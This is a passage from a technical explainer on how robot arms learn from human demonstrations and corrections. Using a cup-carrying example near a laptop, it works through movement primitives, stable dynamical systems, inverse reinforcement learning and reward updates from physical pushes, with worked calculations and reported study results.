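expected position = μ_s + Σ_st Σ_t⁻¹ (t − μ_t),
spread = Σ_s − Σ_st Σ_t⁻¹ Σ_ts.

Σ_t and Σ_s are the variances of time and position, and Σ_st and Σ_ts describe how the two vary together. Where several Gaussians overlap, the software blends their position estimates, weighting each Gaussian by how likely it is at that time.

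The spread determines what the robot tries to preserve. Calinon and colleagues define the metric of imitation by weighting each deviation by the inverse of the variance. Suppose the cup's position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in the middle of the desk and 0.5 centimetres at the coaster. The variances are 25 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.04 and 4. A one-centimetre error therefore counts a hundred times as much at the coaster as in the middle of the desk.

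This works only if the teacher varies whatever is free to vary. An expert gave the demonstrations in these experiments, and Calinon and colleagues warn that a novice may repeat the task much the same way. A narrow spread can then reflect habit, and a wide one can mean the teacher wasn't paying attention to that part of the motion.

Probabilistic movement primitives apply similar statistics to whole motions. The software fits a set of shape weights to each demonstration and records how those weights vary together. Given a new end point, it calculates the most likely motion that ends there. This can determine whether the robot scales the detour or keeps it fixed. If the teacher demonstrates with the coaster at 10, 15 and 20 centimetres and swings out to 30 every time, the detour's width doesn't vary with the coaster's position, so the robot will keep it at about 30 for a coaster at 12. If the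 widest points were 15, 22.5 and 30, the robot would scale the detour instead. The calculation includes how the detour relates to the coaster, but it doesn't include the laptop.

Task-parameterised models account for other objects by describing the same motion in several frames of reference. Calinon and colleagues explain this with a robot that picks up a ball and drops it into a basket. The ball starts in a different place each time, while the basket stays in the same place. The hand's position relative to the ball is consistent during the grasp, and its absolute position is consistent during the drop. Neither description works for the whole task, so the robot has to shift from relying on the first to relying on the second.

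In a task-parameterised model, each relevant object has its own coordinate frame, and the software learns an expected position and a variance in each. To act in a new scene, it moves the frames to where the objects are now and averages their predictions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose someone moves the coaster from 40 to 50 centimetres along the desk. The coaster's frame predicts a final cup position of 50, with a variance of 0.25, and the desk's frame predicts 40, with a variance of 25. The weighted average is (4 × 50 + 0.04 × 40) / 4.04, or 49.9 centimetres, so the cup ends up on the coaster.

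The same mechanism could keep the cup away from the laptop, provided someone gives the laptop a frame and moves the laptop between demonstrations. If the laptop never moves, the model weights its frame and the desk's equally, and if the laptop is moved later, the averaged path would run halfway between the old detour and the right one. A task-parameterised model can therefore represent "stay to the left of the laptop", but only as a regularity in the positions. It cannot represent the teacher's worry about spilling coffee, so it has no basis for treating a tablet or a stack of papers the same way.

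### What the proof of arrival covers

The phase variable in a movement primitive still acts as a clock. If a colleague holds the arm still for a few seconds, the phase keeps advancing and the learned force fades, so the robot can miss part of the detour after the release unless the software resets the phase. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011) remove the clock in *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*. Their method learns a velocity for every position, ẏ = f(y), so an arm that someone has stopped or pushed aside continues from where it is.

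Learning such a function by ordinary regression can produce paths that miss the target. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard fitted three standard regression methods to three demonstrations of a motion in a plane. Away from the demonstrations, many of the resulting paths stopped at the wrong point, and some diverged. With Gaussian mixture regression, even paths close to the demonstrations ended just beside the target.

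They therefore made stability a condition of the learning. A later version, which Figueroa and Billard developed in *A Physically-Consistent Bayesian Non-Parametric Mixture Model for Dynamical System Learning* (2018), uses the form

ẏ = Σ γ_k(y) A_k (y − y*).

The target is y*. Each matrix A_k sets the direction and speed of motion in one region, and the γ_k are blending weights that depend on where the arm is. At the target, every term is zero and the arm stops.

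The proof uses a function that is lowest at the target, like the bottom of a bowl:

V(y) = (y − y*)ᵀ P (y − y*).

P is a matrix that sets the shape of the bowl. If A_kᵀP + PA_k is negative definite for every k, then V decreases at every moment, wherever the arm is, so the motion keeps going downhill and can only settle at the target.

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard prove that the generated motion converges to the target from any starting point, assuming that a lower-level controller can carry out the commanded motion. The theorem doesn't restrict the route. A path over the keyboard satisfies it, and so does one that tips the cup, unless the engineer included the cup's angle in the coordinates. The theorem still holds if the cup slips out halfway and the gripper reaches the coaster empty. The stability proof for dynamic movement primitives has the same scope. It holds because the learned force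 fades and leaves only the spring.

The guarantee can even conflict with an unstated condition. In the simplest case, V is the squared distance to the target, so the cup can never move away from the coaster. If the teacher began by pulling the cup back to get around the laptop, the learned motion could not reproduce that part. Other choices of P allow more shapes, but Freitag, Combrink and Figueroa (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* that the method still has difficulty with more complicated motions.

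### Joining separate demonstrations

Freitag and colleagues combine a robot's existing demonstrations to produce motions it wasn't shown. If one demonstration goes from A to B and another from C to D, and their paths come close to each other, the robot should be able to go from A to D. Their software fits a stable dynamical system to each demonstration and uses its Gaussians as the nodes of a graph. It connects two nodes if their Gaussians overlap enough and the motion at the first leads roughly towards the second. Short, well-aligned connections get lower weights, and a standard shortest-path search finds a route to the new target.

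Two methods turn the route into motion. Stitching fits a single dynamical system to the selected data. Chaining runs a sequence of smaller systems and blends from each to the next, which allows paths that cross themselves but handles large disturbances less well. Both methods are proven to converge.

In simulation, Freitag and colleagues tested every pairing of start and end points in three sets of demonstrations, 242 pairings in all, with four random seeds. Their methods succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the version and the data, while a single dynamical system fitted to all the demonstrations at once succeeded in 14% to 36%. Success meant reaching the goal within 1,000 simulated seconds, so the experiment tests the property that the theorem guarantees. On a real arm, three short demonstrations were enough for two pick-and-place tasks that nobody had demonstrated, although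 one required the robot to run a demonstration backwards. For the real arm, they report completed runs but no success rate.

The method assumes that demonstrations in a shared workspace mark out regions where it is safe to move. That is reasonable for avoiding a fixed plant, the obstacle in the real experiment, but less so when safety depends on what the robot is carrying. If the teacher had also shown the arm reaching over the laptop to fetch a pen, the graph would contain a short route across the keyboard, and the search could send the coffee along it. The current version also works only with positions, so it doesn't represent the tilt of the cup. It also doesn't account for objects that have moved since the demonstrations, which Freitag and colleagues name as a limitation.

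### Keeping the contacts and discarding the path

Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, adapt a demonstration by discarding most of the motion. A person guides the arm through a task once, such as inserting and turning a key. The software divides the recording into phases and classifies each as free movement, sliding along a surface, moving in a straight line or rotating. It keeps these types and the changes of contact between phases, and uses the exact angles and distances only as a first guess.

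A single recording is often ambiguous, because a straight movement could follow a groove or just happen to be straight on a flat surface. The robot therefore replays the demonstration and pushes sideways during each contact phase to check whether something blocks it. When it later performs the task, it turns the part until the part comes free, whatever the angle.

Li and Brock taught the robot one insertion puzzle and tested it on that puzzle and two others that needed different movements. The robot solved each puzzle in 10 of 10 trials. A method that replayed the recorded path relative to the puzzle solved the original in 9 of 10 trials and the others in none. Four neural-network and retrieval methods, with 30 demonstrations each, completed none of the puzzles.

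A second door lock was harder, and the policy learned on the first lock failed in all 20 trials across two positions. It succeeded in 15 of 20 trials after one hand-guided correction, and in all 20 after a second correction that showed it how to wiggle the key. Across four latches, it succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, with an extra demonstration of the grasp for each new latch.

These are strong results for so little teaching, though the setup helped. The researchers put textured stickers on objects so that the camera could align itself, started several tasks with the part already in the gripper, and tuned the force limits to the object. They argue that more data is unlikely to replace built-in knowledge of contact, because tiny differences in contact lead to very different outcomes and skilled people rarely demonstrate a jam. Their experiments don't test that claim, since 30 demonstrations is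 a very small dataset for a neural network.

In these tasks the method recovers part of the teacher's intent, since "turn until it comes free" is much closer to what the teacher wants than "turn by 120 degrees". It can do this because a lock or a pin resists the robot until the condition is met. There is no such resistance when a cup of coffee comes too close to a laptop. For free movement, Li and Brock's robot replays the recorded path relative to an object that its camera has found, and it has no collision avoidance. In a furniture-assembly test, the one failure in ten trials followed a collision between the robot and a board. Li and Brock add that the approach would fail at writing or drawing, where the shape of the motion is itself the goal.

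### Adding symbolic steps

*SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a system from the University of Pennsylvania, combines stable dynamical systems with a planner that chooses the order of the steps. It divides demonstrations according to which object is moving, and a vision-language model identifies the object that each movement relates to. SymSkill uses the positions to learn predicates, statements that are either true or false, such as "the lid is on the pan". It then learns operators, each of which links a movement to the predicates that must be true beforehand, those that must stay true during it, and those that it changes.

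The planner searches for a sequence of operators that achieves a given goal. While the robot moves, the software checks the required predicates and makes a new plan if one fails. In a test on a real arm, the goal was to put a banana on a plate. When a person closed the lid of the pan that held the banana, the robot replanned and opened it. When the person moved the plate, the robot adapted its movement without replanning, because the software defines that movement relative to the plate.

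Shao and colleagues tested 12 single-step kitchen tasks in simulation, with 5 to 10 demonstrations and 10 trials per task. The full system succeeded in 85% of trials, and in about 65% without monitoring and replanning. When they replaced the dynamical systems with Diffusion Policy, a neural-network method that normally learns from far more data, success fell to 3.3%. They had reduced the variety of the scenes, for example by keeping only cabinets that open to the left. The full system did worst at moving an item from the counter to the stove, succeeding in 2 of 10 trials. Such failures occurred mostly because the arm hit tall containers.

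The operators that must keep certain predicates true are the nearest thing in this family of methods to an explicit constraint. But the software finds these predicates by listing everything that was true in all the relevant demonstrations. From five minutes of play recorded by a person with a handheld gripper, the system learned 11 operators. The one for picking an object up from a red plate also required the object to be in another container, only because that was true in every relevant demonstration. An engineer can read the list and delete such a condition.

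SymSkill also treats every object that the robot is not holding or approaching as an ellipsoid and steers around it. The robot would therefore avoid hitting the laptop, but that rule comes from the programmers, not from the teacher's detour. A path over the laptop would satisfy the rule as well as one around the side. The goals of the longer tasks also came from outside the demonstrations. Shao and colleagues specified by hand that the banana should end up on the plate, or that the cheese should be on the counter and the cabinet door closed.

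## The view that a demonstration is evidence of a goal

For some tasks, copying the teacher's motion isn't enough even when nothing in the scene has moved. In *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997), Atkeson and Schaal had a humanlike robot arm learn from a demonstration to swing a pendulum from hanging below its hand to standing upright, and found that mimicking the demonstrated motion was not adequate. This is probably because the hand moves only the pivot, so the pendulum gains height only if each movement comes at the right moment in its swing. A different grip or a small lag in the arm upsets the timing, and the same hand movement then adds less energy.

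The robot instead derived a reward function from the demonstration, learned a model of the task from its own repeated attempts, and computed a policy from the two. It learned the task quickly this way. The demonstration gave the robot a standard for judging its attempts, and it learned through practice which movements would meet that standard.

The reward still depended on the recording, because it penalised squared deviation from the demonstrated trajectory. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that such a reward suits only tasks where the aim is to mimic the expert's trajectory. In the coffee task, this reward would favour the old detour even after someone had moved the laptop, whereas a penalty on closeness to the laptop would still apply.

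### Why infer a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that explains observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted the reward rather than the policy because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient.

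Abbeel and Ng use driving to make the argument. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a preferred lane and several other things. These trade-offs apply on every trip, even though traffic changes and the driver can't repeat yesterday's exact path.

For a robot arm, this means inferring the weights once, then measuring where objects are in each new scene and planning from scratch. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the expert has a reward function that would produce the desired behaviour if the robot planned with it in the new environment. This can fail if, for example, the teacher swings wide only because the laptop is open and would pass close to a closed one. No single weight on distance fits both cases, so the robot would need a feature for whether the laptop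 is open.

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell needed criteria for choosing among them. They preferred rewards that make the demonstrated action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These criteria are reasonable, but the teacher's actual reward may not meet them.

### Matching what the teacher achieved

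Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the teacher without identifying the teacher's reward. An invented version of the coffee task shows how it works. The arm can take one of three paths to the coaster, each with a length and a score for how close the cup comes to the laptop:

| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A, straight over the keyboard | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, a moderate detour | 1.4 | 0.2 |
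| C, a wide detour | 2.0 | 0 |

The method adds up each feature over the whole motion and averages the totals over many runs. Abbeel and Ng call these averages feature expectations and define them as

μ = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later moments count slightly less. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected total reward is w·μ, the weights multiplied by the feature expectations. For any weights w whose overall length is at most 1,

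|w·μ_robot − w·μ_teacher| ≤ ‖μ_robot − μ_teacher‖.

A robot whose feature expectations are close to the teacher's therefore earns nearly the same reward as the teacher, whatever the teacher's weights are.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the teacher beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is tiny.

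Suppose the teacher shows B and the algorithm starts with A. The weights that most favour B over A reward distance from the laptop, but they also reward length, because B is longer. The best path under these weights is C. In the next round, the weights have to favour B over both A and C, so they penalise length and closeness to the laptop equally, which makes B the best path. The first weights badly misdescribed the teacher, who doesn't want a longer path, but the algorithm still arrived at the right behaviour.

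Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are sufficient. With four features, their formula gives about 4,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance that the robot falls short of the teacher by no more than a tenth of the maximum possible reward. That is too many for a person to give by guiding an arm by hand. But the formula covers the worst case, and a single two-minute demonstration was enough in their driving experiment.

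In one experiment, a researcher drove a simulated car on a motorway in five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. Judged by eye, the learned controllers reproduced every style. In the careful style, the researcher and the learned controller each spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The researcher never hit anything, and the controller almost never did.

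Two of the bad styles are more revealing. In one, the driver stayed off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The car was in collision 6% of the time in both demonstrations. For the driver who aimed at other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108, the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng report for that style. For the driver who ignored them, it gave collisions 0.009 and the middle lane 0.813. The weights therefore distinguished a driver who wanted to hit cars from one who didn't care about them. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, and they picked each final policy by inspection, so this is only an encouraging example.

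Matching averages also allows behaviour the teacher would hate. If the teacher demonstrates a path of length 1.5 and closeness 0.5, a robot could match those averages by tossing a coin before each run to choose between A and C, and about half the cups of coffee would cross the keyboard. The guarantee still holds, because a teacher whose reward is a weighted sum of length and closeness would be indifferent between the coin toss and the demonstrated path. But a teacher who never wants coffee carried over the keyboard would prefer the demonstrated path.

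### Making better paths more likely

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the fact that many different mixtures of paths match the same averages. They choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability over the paths as evenly as the averages allow. Any other choice would add a preference for which the demonstrations give no evidence. They show that the result always has the same form:

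P(path) = exp(β × reward) / Z.

Z is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

Ziebart and colleagues write the formula without β, which has the same effect as making β part of the weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes it as a measure of how rationally the person optimises the reward they have in mind. At β = 0 the person picks paths at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best one. Because the model allows for mistakes, the robot can learn from an imperfect teacher. Ziebart and colleagues note that earlier methods that looked for the widest margin had trouble when no reward made the demonstrated behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

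The formula gives the probability of a path if the reward is known. To go in the other direction, the robot can use Bayes' rule:

P(w | path) = P(path | w) P(w) / Σ P(path | w′) P(w′),

where the sum runs over all the candidate weights w′. Ho, Littman and colleagues model an observer in this way in *Showing versus Doing*, with every candidate reward equally likely at the start.

Suppose the teacher's reward is −length − w × closeness, β is 5, and the robot considers only three values of w: 0 (the teacher doesn't care about the laptop), 2 (moderate concern), and 5 (strong concern). The robot treats all three as equally likely before the teacher demonstrates B.

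| | w = 0 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Reward of B | −1.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Reward of C | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Probability of this w after seeing B | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

For w = 2, the three exponentials are exp(−15), exp(−9) and exp(−10). Dividing each by exp(−9), the value for B, gives 0.002, 1 and 0.37, so the probability of B is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The last row shows each probability of B divided by the sum of the three probabilities of B. A teacher who didn't care about the laptop would probably have gone straight, and a very worried one would probably have gone wide, so one demonstration of B is evidence against both.

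How much the robot learns depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the same demonstration gives the three weights probabilities of 0.27, 0.39 and 0.33, because a teacher that careless might have taken any of the paths. With β = 5, a second demonstration of B would raise the probability of w = 2 to 0.95. But this calculation treats the two demonstrations as independent choices, and the second provides less evidence if the teacher repeats the path out of habit.

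The robot can also consider weights other than the three candidates. Ziebart and colleagues adjust the weights gradually until the demonstrations are as likely as possible. The direction of each adjustment is the difference between the teacher's average features and those the model predicts. At w = 0, the model predicts an average closeness of 0.90, while the teacher's path has 0.2, so the weight must increase. At w = 2, the prediction is 0.15, which is too cautious. The two agree at a weight of about 1.3. Once the averages agree for every feature, the guarantee from feature matching also applies.

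### Planning again after the laptop moves

Now someone moves the laptop to the side, into the space where B used to curve. The path lengths stay the same, but closeness is now 0.3 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.2 for C. With w = 2, the rewards are −1.6, −3.4 and −2.4, so the robot carries the cup straight to the coaster, along a path nobody demonstrated. The straight path is also best under the other two weights, so the robot's remaining uncertainty about the teacher doesn't affect its choice.

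Suppose instead that the laptop stands between A and B, so that both have a closeness of 0.4 and C has 0. The expected reward over the three weights is −1.85 for A and −2.0 for C. The robot would take A, but there is a 12% chance that the teacher has a weight of 5 and would much prefer C. An engineer who worries more about ruined laptops than about long detours could have the robot plan for the larger weight.

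Ziebart and colleagues used taxi trips to test whether a reward carries over from one journey to another. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They learned a single set of weights from trips to many destinations and used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips.

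On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival method for inferring rewards. The improvement over the rival is small but statistically significant. The model also received the start and destination of every trip, so the test concerned the drivers' preferences along the way. The equivalent would be to give the arm the coaster's location and let it infer how to treat the laptop.

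### What the robot has to know already

In the table of three paths, someone had already chosen length and closeness to the laptop as the features that mattered. Without closeness, no weight could have expressed the teacher's concern, and B would have looked like a clumsy attempt at A. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features don't quite capture the true reward, performance falls in proportion to the part they miss. Small omissions therefore do little harm, but leaving out closeness to the laptop would not be a small one in the coffee task.

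The robot also needs a model of the scene to predict what each possible motion would do. Ziebart and colleagues had a complete road map, and Abbeel and Ng ran their experiments in simulators. The pendulum robot had to learn its model by practising. An arm carrying coffee can calculate its own motion well, but it depends on its cameras to locate the laptop. If the laptop's measured position is wrong, the arm will make a bad plan even with a correct reward.

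The hardest part of the calculation is Z, which covers every path the teacher could have taken. An arm that could move one step in any of six directions at each of 20 moments would have 6²⁰ possible paths, or about 3.7 million billion. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by working backwards from the destination. For each road segment, their algorithm stores a single total for all the routes that continue from there. A forward pass then calculates how often the model's driver would use each segment.

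This is practical for the roughly 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh. But dividing the range of each of an arm's seven joints into 100 positions would produce 100 trillion combinations to store. For continuous motion, Z becomes an integral over all trajectories (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), which the software usually has to estimate for an arm.

Merker and colleagues do this with importance sampling. The software generates N sample trajectories, calculates exp(β × reward) for each, divides by the probability q with which it generated that trajectory, and takes the average:

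Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(β × reward(τᵢ)) / q(τᵢ).

The division corrects for the software generating some trajectories more often than others, but not for trajectories it never generates. If the samples in the coffee example included A and B but not C, a demonstration of B would leave w = 2 and w = 5 equally likely, at 0.47 each. The evidence against strong concern was that the teacher chose B over the wider detour, C, and the robot can't use that evidence if C isn't among the samples. Its conclusion about the teacher therefore depends partly on which alternatives the software happened to generate.

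### Neural-network rewards on real arms

Researchers have tried to rely less on hand-picked features by having a neural network compute the reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces this work from a 2015 neural-network version of the maximum-entropy method, to a 2016 version that added importance sampling, to a 2018 version that borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. In *Guided Cost Learning*, the 2016 work, Finn, Levine and Abbeel applied the approach to robotics. A related version, maximum causal entropy, handles tasks in which actions have random outcomes. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

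A network that receives raw measurements can discover features that no engineer listed, but it can also learn coincidental patterns. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied this problem with an arm that hands over a coffee mug near a laptop and a person. Their network receives 19 numbers that describe the position and rotation of the hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. If the teacher cares only about the laptop, only the six coordinates of the hand and the laptop matter. With few demonstrations, the person's position or the hand's rotation may fit the teacher's paths equally well.

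Hwang and colleagues therefore pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the software adds random noise to each of the other numbers and penalises the network if its reward changes:

penalty = Σ |reward(state with noise in one irrelevant number) − reward(state)|.

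The sum covers every irrelevant number in every state. The network can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. In simulation, deleting the marked numbers instead worked poorly because the language model's choices were imperfect. A network that received the instruction as an ordinary input, without the penalty, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably.

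For the test on a real arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. They recorded 24 for each of 50 assigned preferences, which were combinations of things to approach, avoid or ignore. Hwang and colleagues then tested the trained networks on preferences that were not in the training data, having each network choose the best trajectory from a test set. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best available trajectory and the chosen one.

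The penalty reduced average regret by 44.8% compared with the network that had only the instruction as input. When the researchers supplied the correct relevance marks themselves, the reduction was 59.4%, so the language model's mistakes reduced the benefit.

These results support the idea that a robot can infer what a teacher cares about from hand-guided motion and apply it to a preference it hasn't seen before. However, the conditions were favourable because the teachers were experts following assigned preferences, and the robot selected from existing trajectories, which is easier than planning a new one. The language model also had to supply information that the demonstrations did not contain.

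Even with the network, researchers must decide in advance what the robot should measure. The 19 numbers include the laptop's position because the researchers put it there. They would not include the position of a tablet left on the desk, so the network could not learn to keep coffee away from the tablet, however many demonstrations the teachers gave.

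## The view that a teacher's push is a message to interpret

A robot that learns from complete demonstrations learns before it starts work. Suppose it has learned the wrong weights, and halfway along the desk it is about to carry the coffee over the laptop. Someone sitting there will probably push the arm aside.

According to Losey and colleagues, some robots resist such a push as a disturbance, some go limp and let the person lead, and most use impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring. In each case the arm returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep holding it away from the laptop until the cup has passed.

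Anca Dragan, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and Andreea Bobu, roboticists who developed this line of work at Berkeley and partner universities, think a person's push carries information that the robot should use. The robot planned the path that scored best under its reward function. If a person pushes the arm off that path, the path was probably wrong for them, and so was the reward function behind it. The robot should therefore treat the push as a correction, change the weights in its reward function, and replan the rest of the task. Other systems instead store corrections as extra training data for a policy.

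Information also passes from the robot to the person. Losey and colleagues keep the arm slightly springy during a push, so the person can feel where it is heading and whether it needs another correction.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues start from the usual weighted sum, θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights and φ the list of features. They subtract a penalty for the person's effort, because the robot shouldn't rely on being pushed. In principle, the robot could compute the best response to every push under every possible θ, but that would take far too long for an arm that must react immediately, so they simplify the problem in three steps.

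The software begins by turning the push into a whole path:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U.

Here ξ_R is the planned path, and U is the push at the moment it happened and zero otherwise. The number μ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A spreads the change to neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly while its ends stay fixed. The result, ξ_H, is a guess at the path the person would have preferred.

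Next, the software assumes that people are more likely to indicate paths that score well for them and need little effort:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and λ sets the cost of effort. Turning this into a probability means dividing by a total over all possible paths, which is the same difficulty that Z causes in inverse reinforcement learning. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the total using only the neighbourhood of the planned path, which gives

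P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

Finally, the robot looks for weights that make all the pushes so far likely without straying far from its initial weights, θ₀. It maximises

Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α.

The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)], or, for one push at a time,

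θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

A feature's weight goes up if the push increases that feature and down if the push reduces it. The constant α sets how far a single push moves the weights.

Suppose the robot cares only about keeping the path short, so it goes straight over the keyboard. A push bends the path so that closeness to the laptop falls by 0.6 and length grows by 0.2. With α = 1, the update is:

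| | Length | Closeness to laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the push | −1.0 | 0 |
| Change in the feature | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Weight after the push | −0.8 | −0.6 |

In the earlier example, the robot could go straight over the keyboard (A), take a moderate detour (B) or take a wide detour (C). Under the new weights, these paths score −1.40, −1.24 and −1.60, so one push is enough to switch the robot to the moderate detour. The robot would also steer away from a second laptop further along, even though nobody had pushed it away from that one.

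But the push has also changed the weight on length, although the person never meant that long paths are fine. Going around the laptop makes the path longer, so every such push has this side effect. After two more pushes with the same effect, perhaps at other desks, the weights would be −0.4 and −1.8, and the robot would take the wide detour at the first desk. After six pushes in all, the weight on length would be positive, and the robot would choose longer paths even with nothing to avoid.

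Losey and colleagues hold the weight on length fixed in their simulations, which avoids this error. But other features can still change by accident, for example when someone pulling the cup down towards the table also tilts it.

The robot also keeps only a single best guess at the weights, without tracking how uncertain that guess is. *Including Uncertainty When Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) adds this tracking with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate together with its uncertainty. The robot can then ask for information or take fewer risks when it is uncertain.

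### Testing the idea on people

Bajcsy and colleagues compared the learning robot with one under ordinary impedance control. Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, supervised a seven-joint arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

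With the learning robot, people used less total force and pushed for less time, and the robot's behaviour was closer to the target. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated the robot on seven-point scales, where higher was better. Its score rose from 1.7 to 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and from 1.8 to 4.8 for working with them.

Participants did not find the learning robot easier to predict than the ordinary one, with scores of 4.7 and 4.9 respectively. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". That is a weakness if teaching is supposed to be an exchange, because people who can't tell what the robot has learned don't know what to correct next.

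The comparison was also easy for the learning robot to win, because an impedance controller cannot learn. The learning robot had only one unknown weight in each task, so it never had to decide whether a push was about the laptop or something else.

In a simulation, Losey and colleagues compared the learning robot with a stronger baseline, a robot that bends its path in response to each push but doesn't change its weights. The learning robot avoided the laptop after four corrections. The path-bending robot improved only near the points where the simulated person had pushed, and needed more corrections and effort.

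### Changing one feature at a time

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) announced the group's paper on handling accidental changes, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. The robot assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, so it updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example above, the push changed closeness by 0.6 and length by 0.2, so the weight on closeness becomes −0.6 and the weight on length stays at −1.

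The rule depends on how the engineer scales the features, because finding the one that "changed most" can mean comparing centimetres with degrees. Losey and colleagues so scale the features to be equally sensitive. The rule can also pick the wrong feature. If a clumsy push tilts the cup more than it moves the cup away from the laptop, the robot learns only about the tilt.

In simulation, the rule helped when the person was imprecise. A simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves by accident had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot changed every weight, and 3.56 when it changed only one. With a perfectly precise simulated person, the two rules did equally well.

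The evidence from real people is mixed. Losey and colleagues had 12 people correct an arm carrying a cup too high. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other the cup's angle was wrong too. When both were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method preserved the correct weight on the cup's angle but learned the height significantly less well, possibly because some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the wrong weight.

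In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo mistakes. But they knew which rule the robot was using, which could have influenced their ratings. How long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly. The rule therefore looks useful when several things need fixing, but its benefit looks doubtful when only one does.

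### Reading several pushes together

Both update rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a robot. Two arms are carrying a full grocery bag to the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but squeezes the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will infer that squeezing the bag doesn't matter.

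Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate set of weights:

D = Σ δ^(K−i) R(ξᵢ, θ) − γ Σ ‖uᵢ‖².

R(ξᵢ, θ) is the reward of the path after push i, and uᵢ is the push itself. The constant δ makes earlier pushes count less, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The software compares this score with the best score any sequence of K pushes could have achieved under the same weights. If someone wants the bag on the other side without crushing it, the best available sequence includes a small temporary squeeze, so the squeeze barely counts against those weights.

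In a test with nine people and two real arms, the robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used the sequence of pushes, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it used each push separately, which is no better than guessing. In an online simulation with 15 people and a single robot, using only the final path worked about as well as using the sequence. One arm carrying coffee may be closer to that simpler case. The method also needs a list of candidate weights in advance, because finding the best sequence is too slow during a push.

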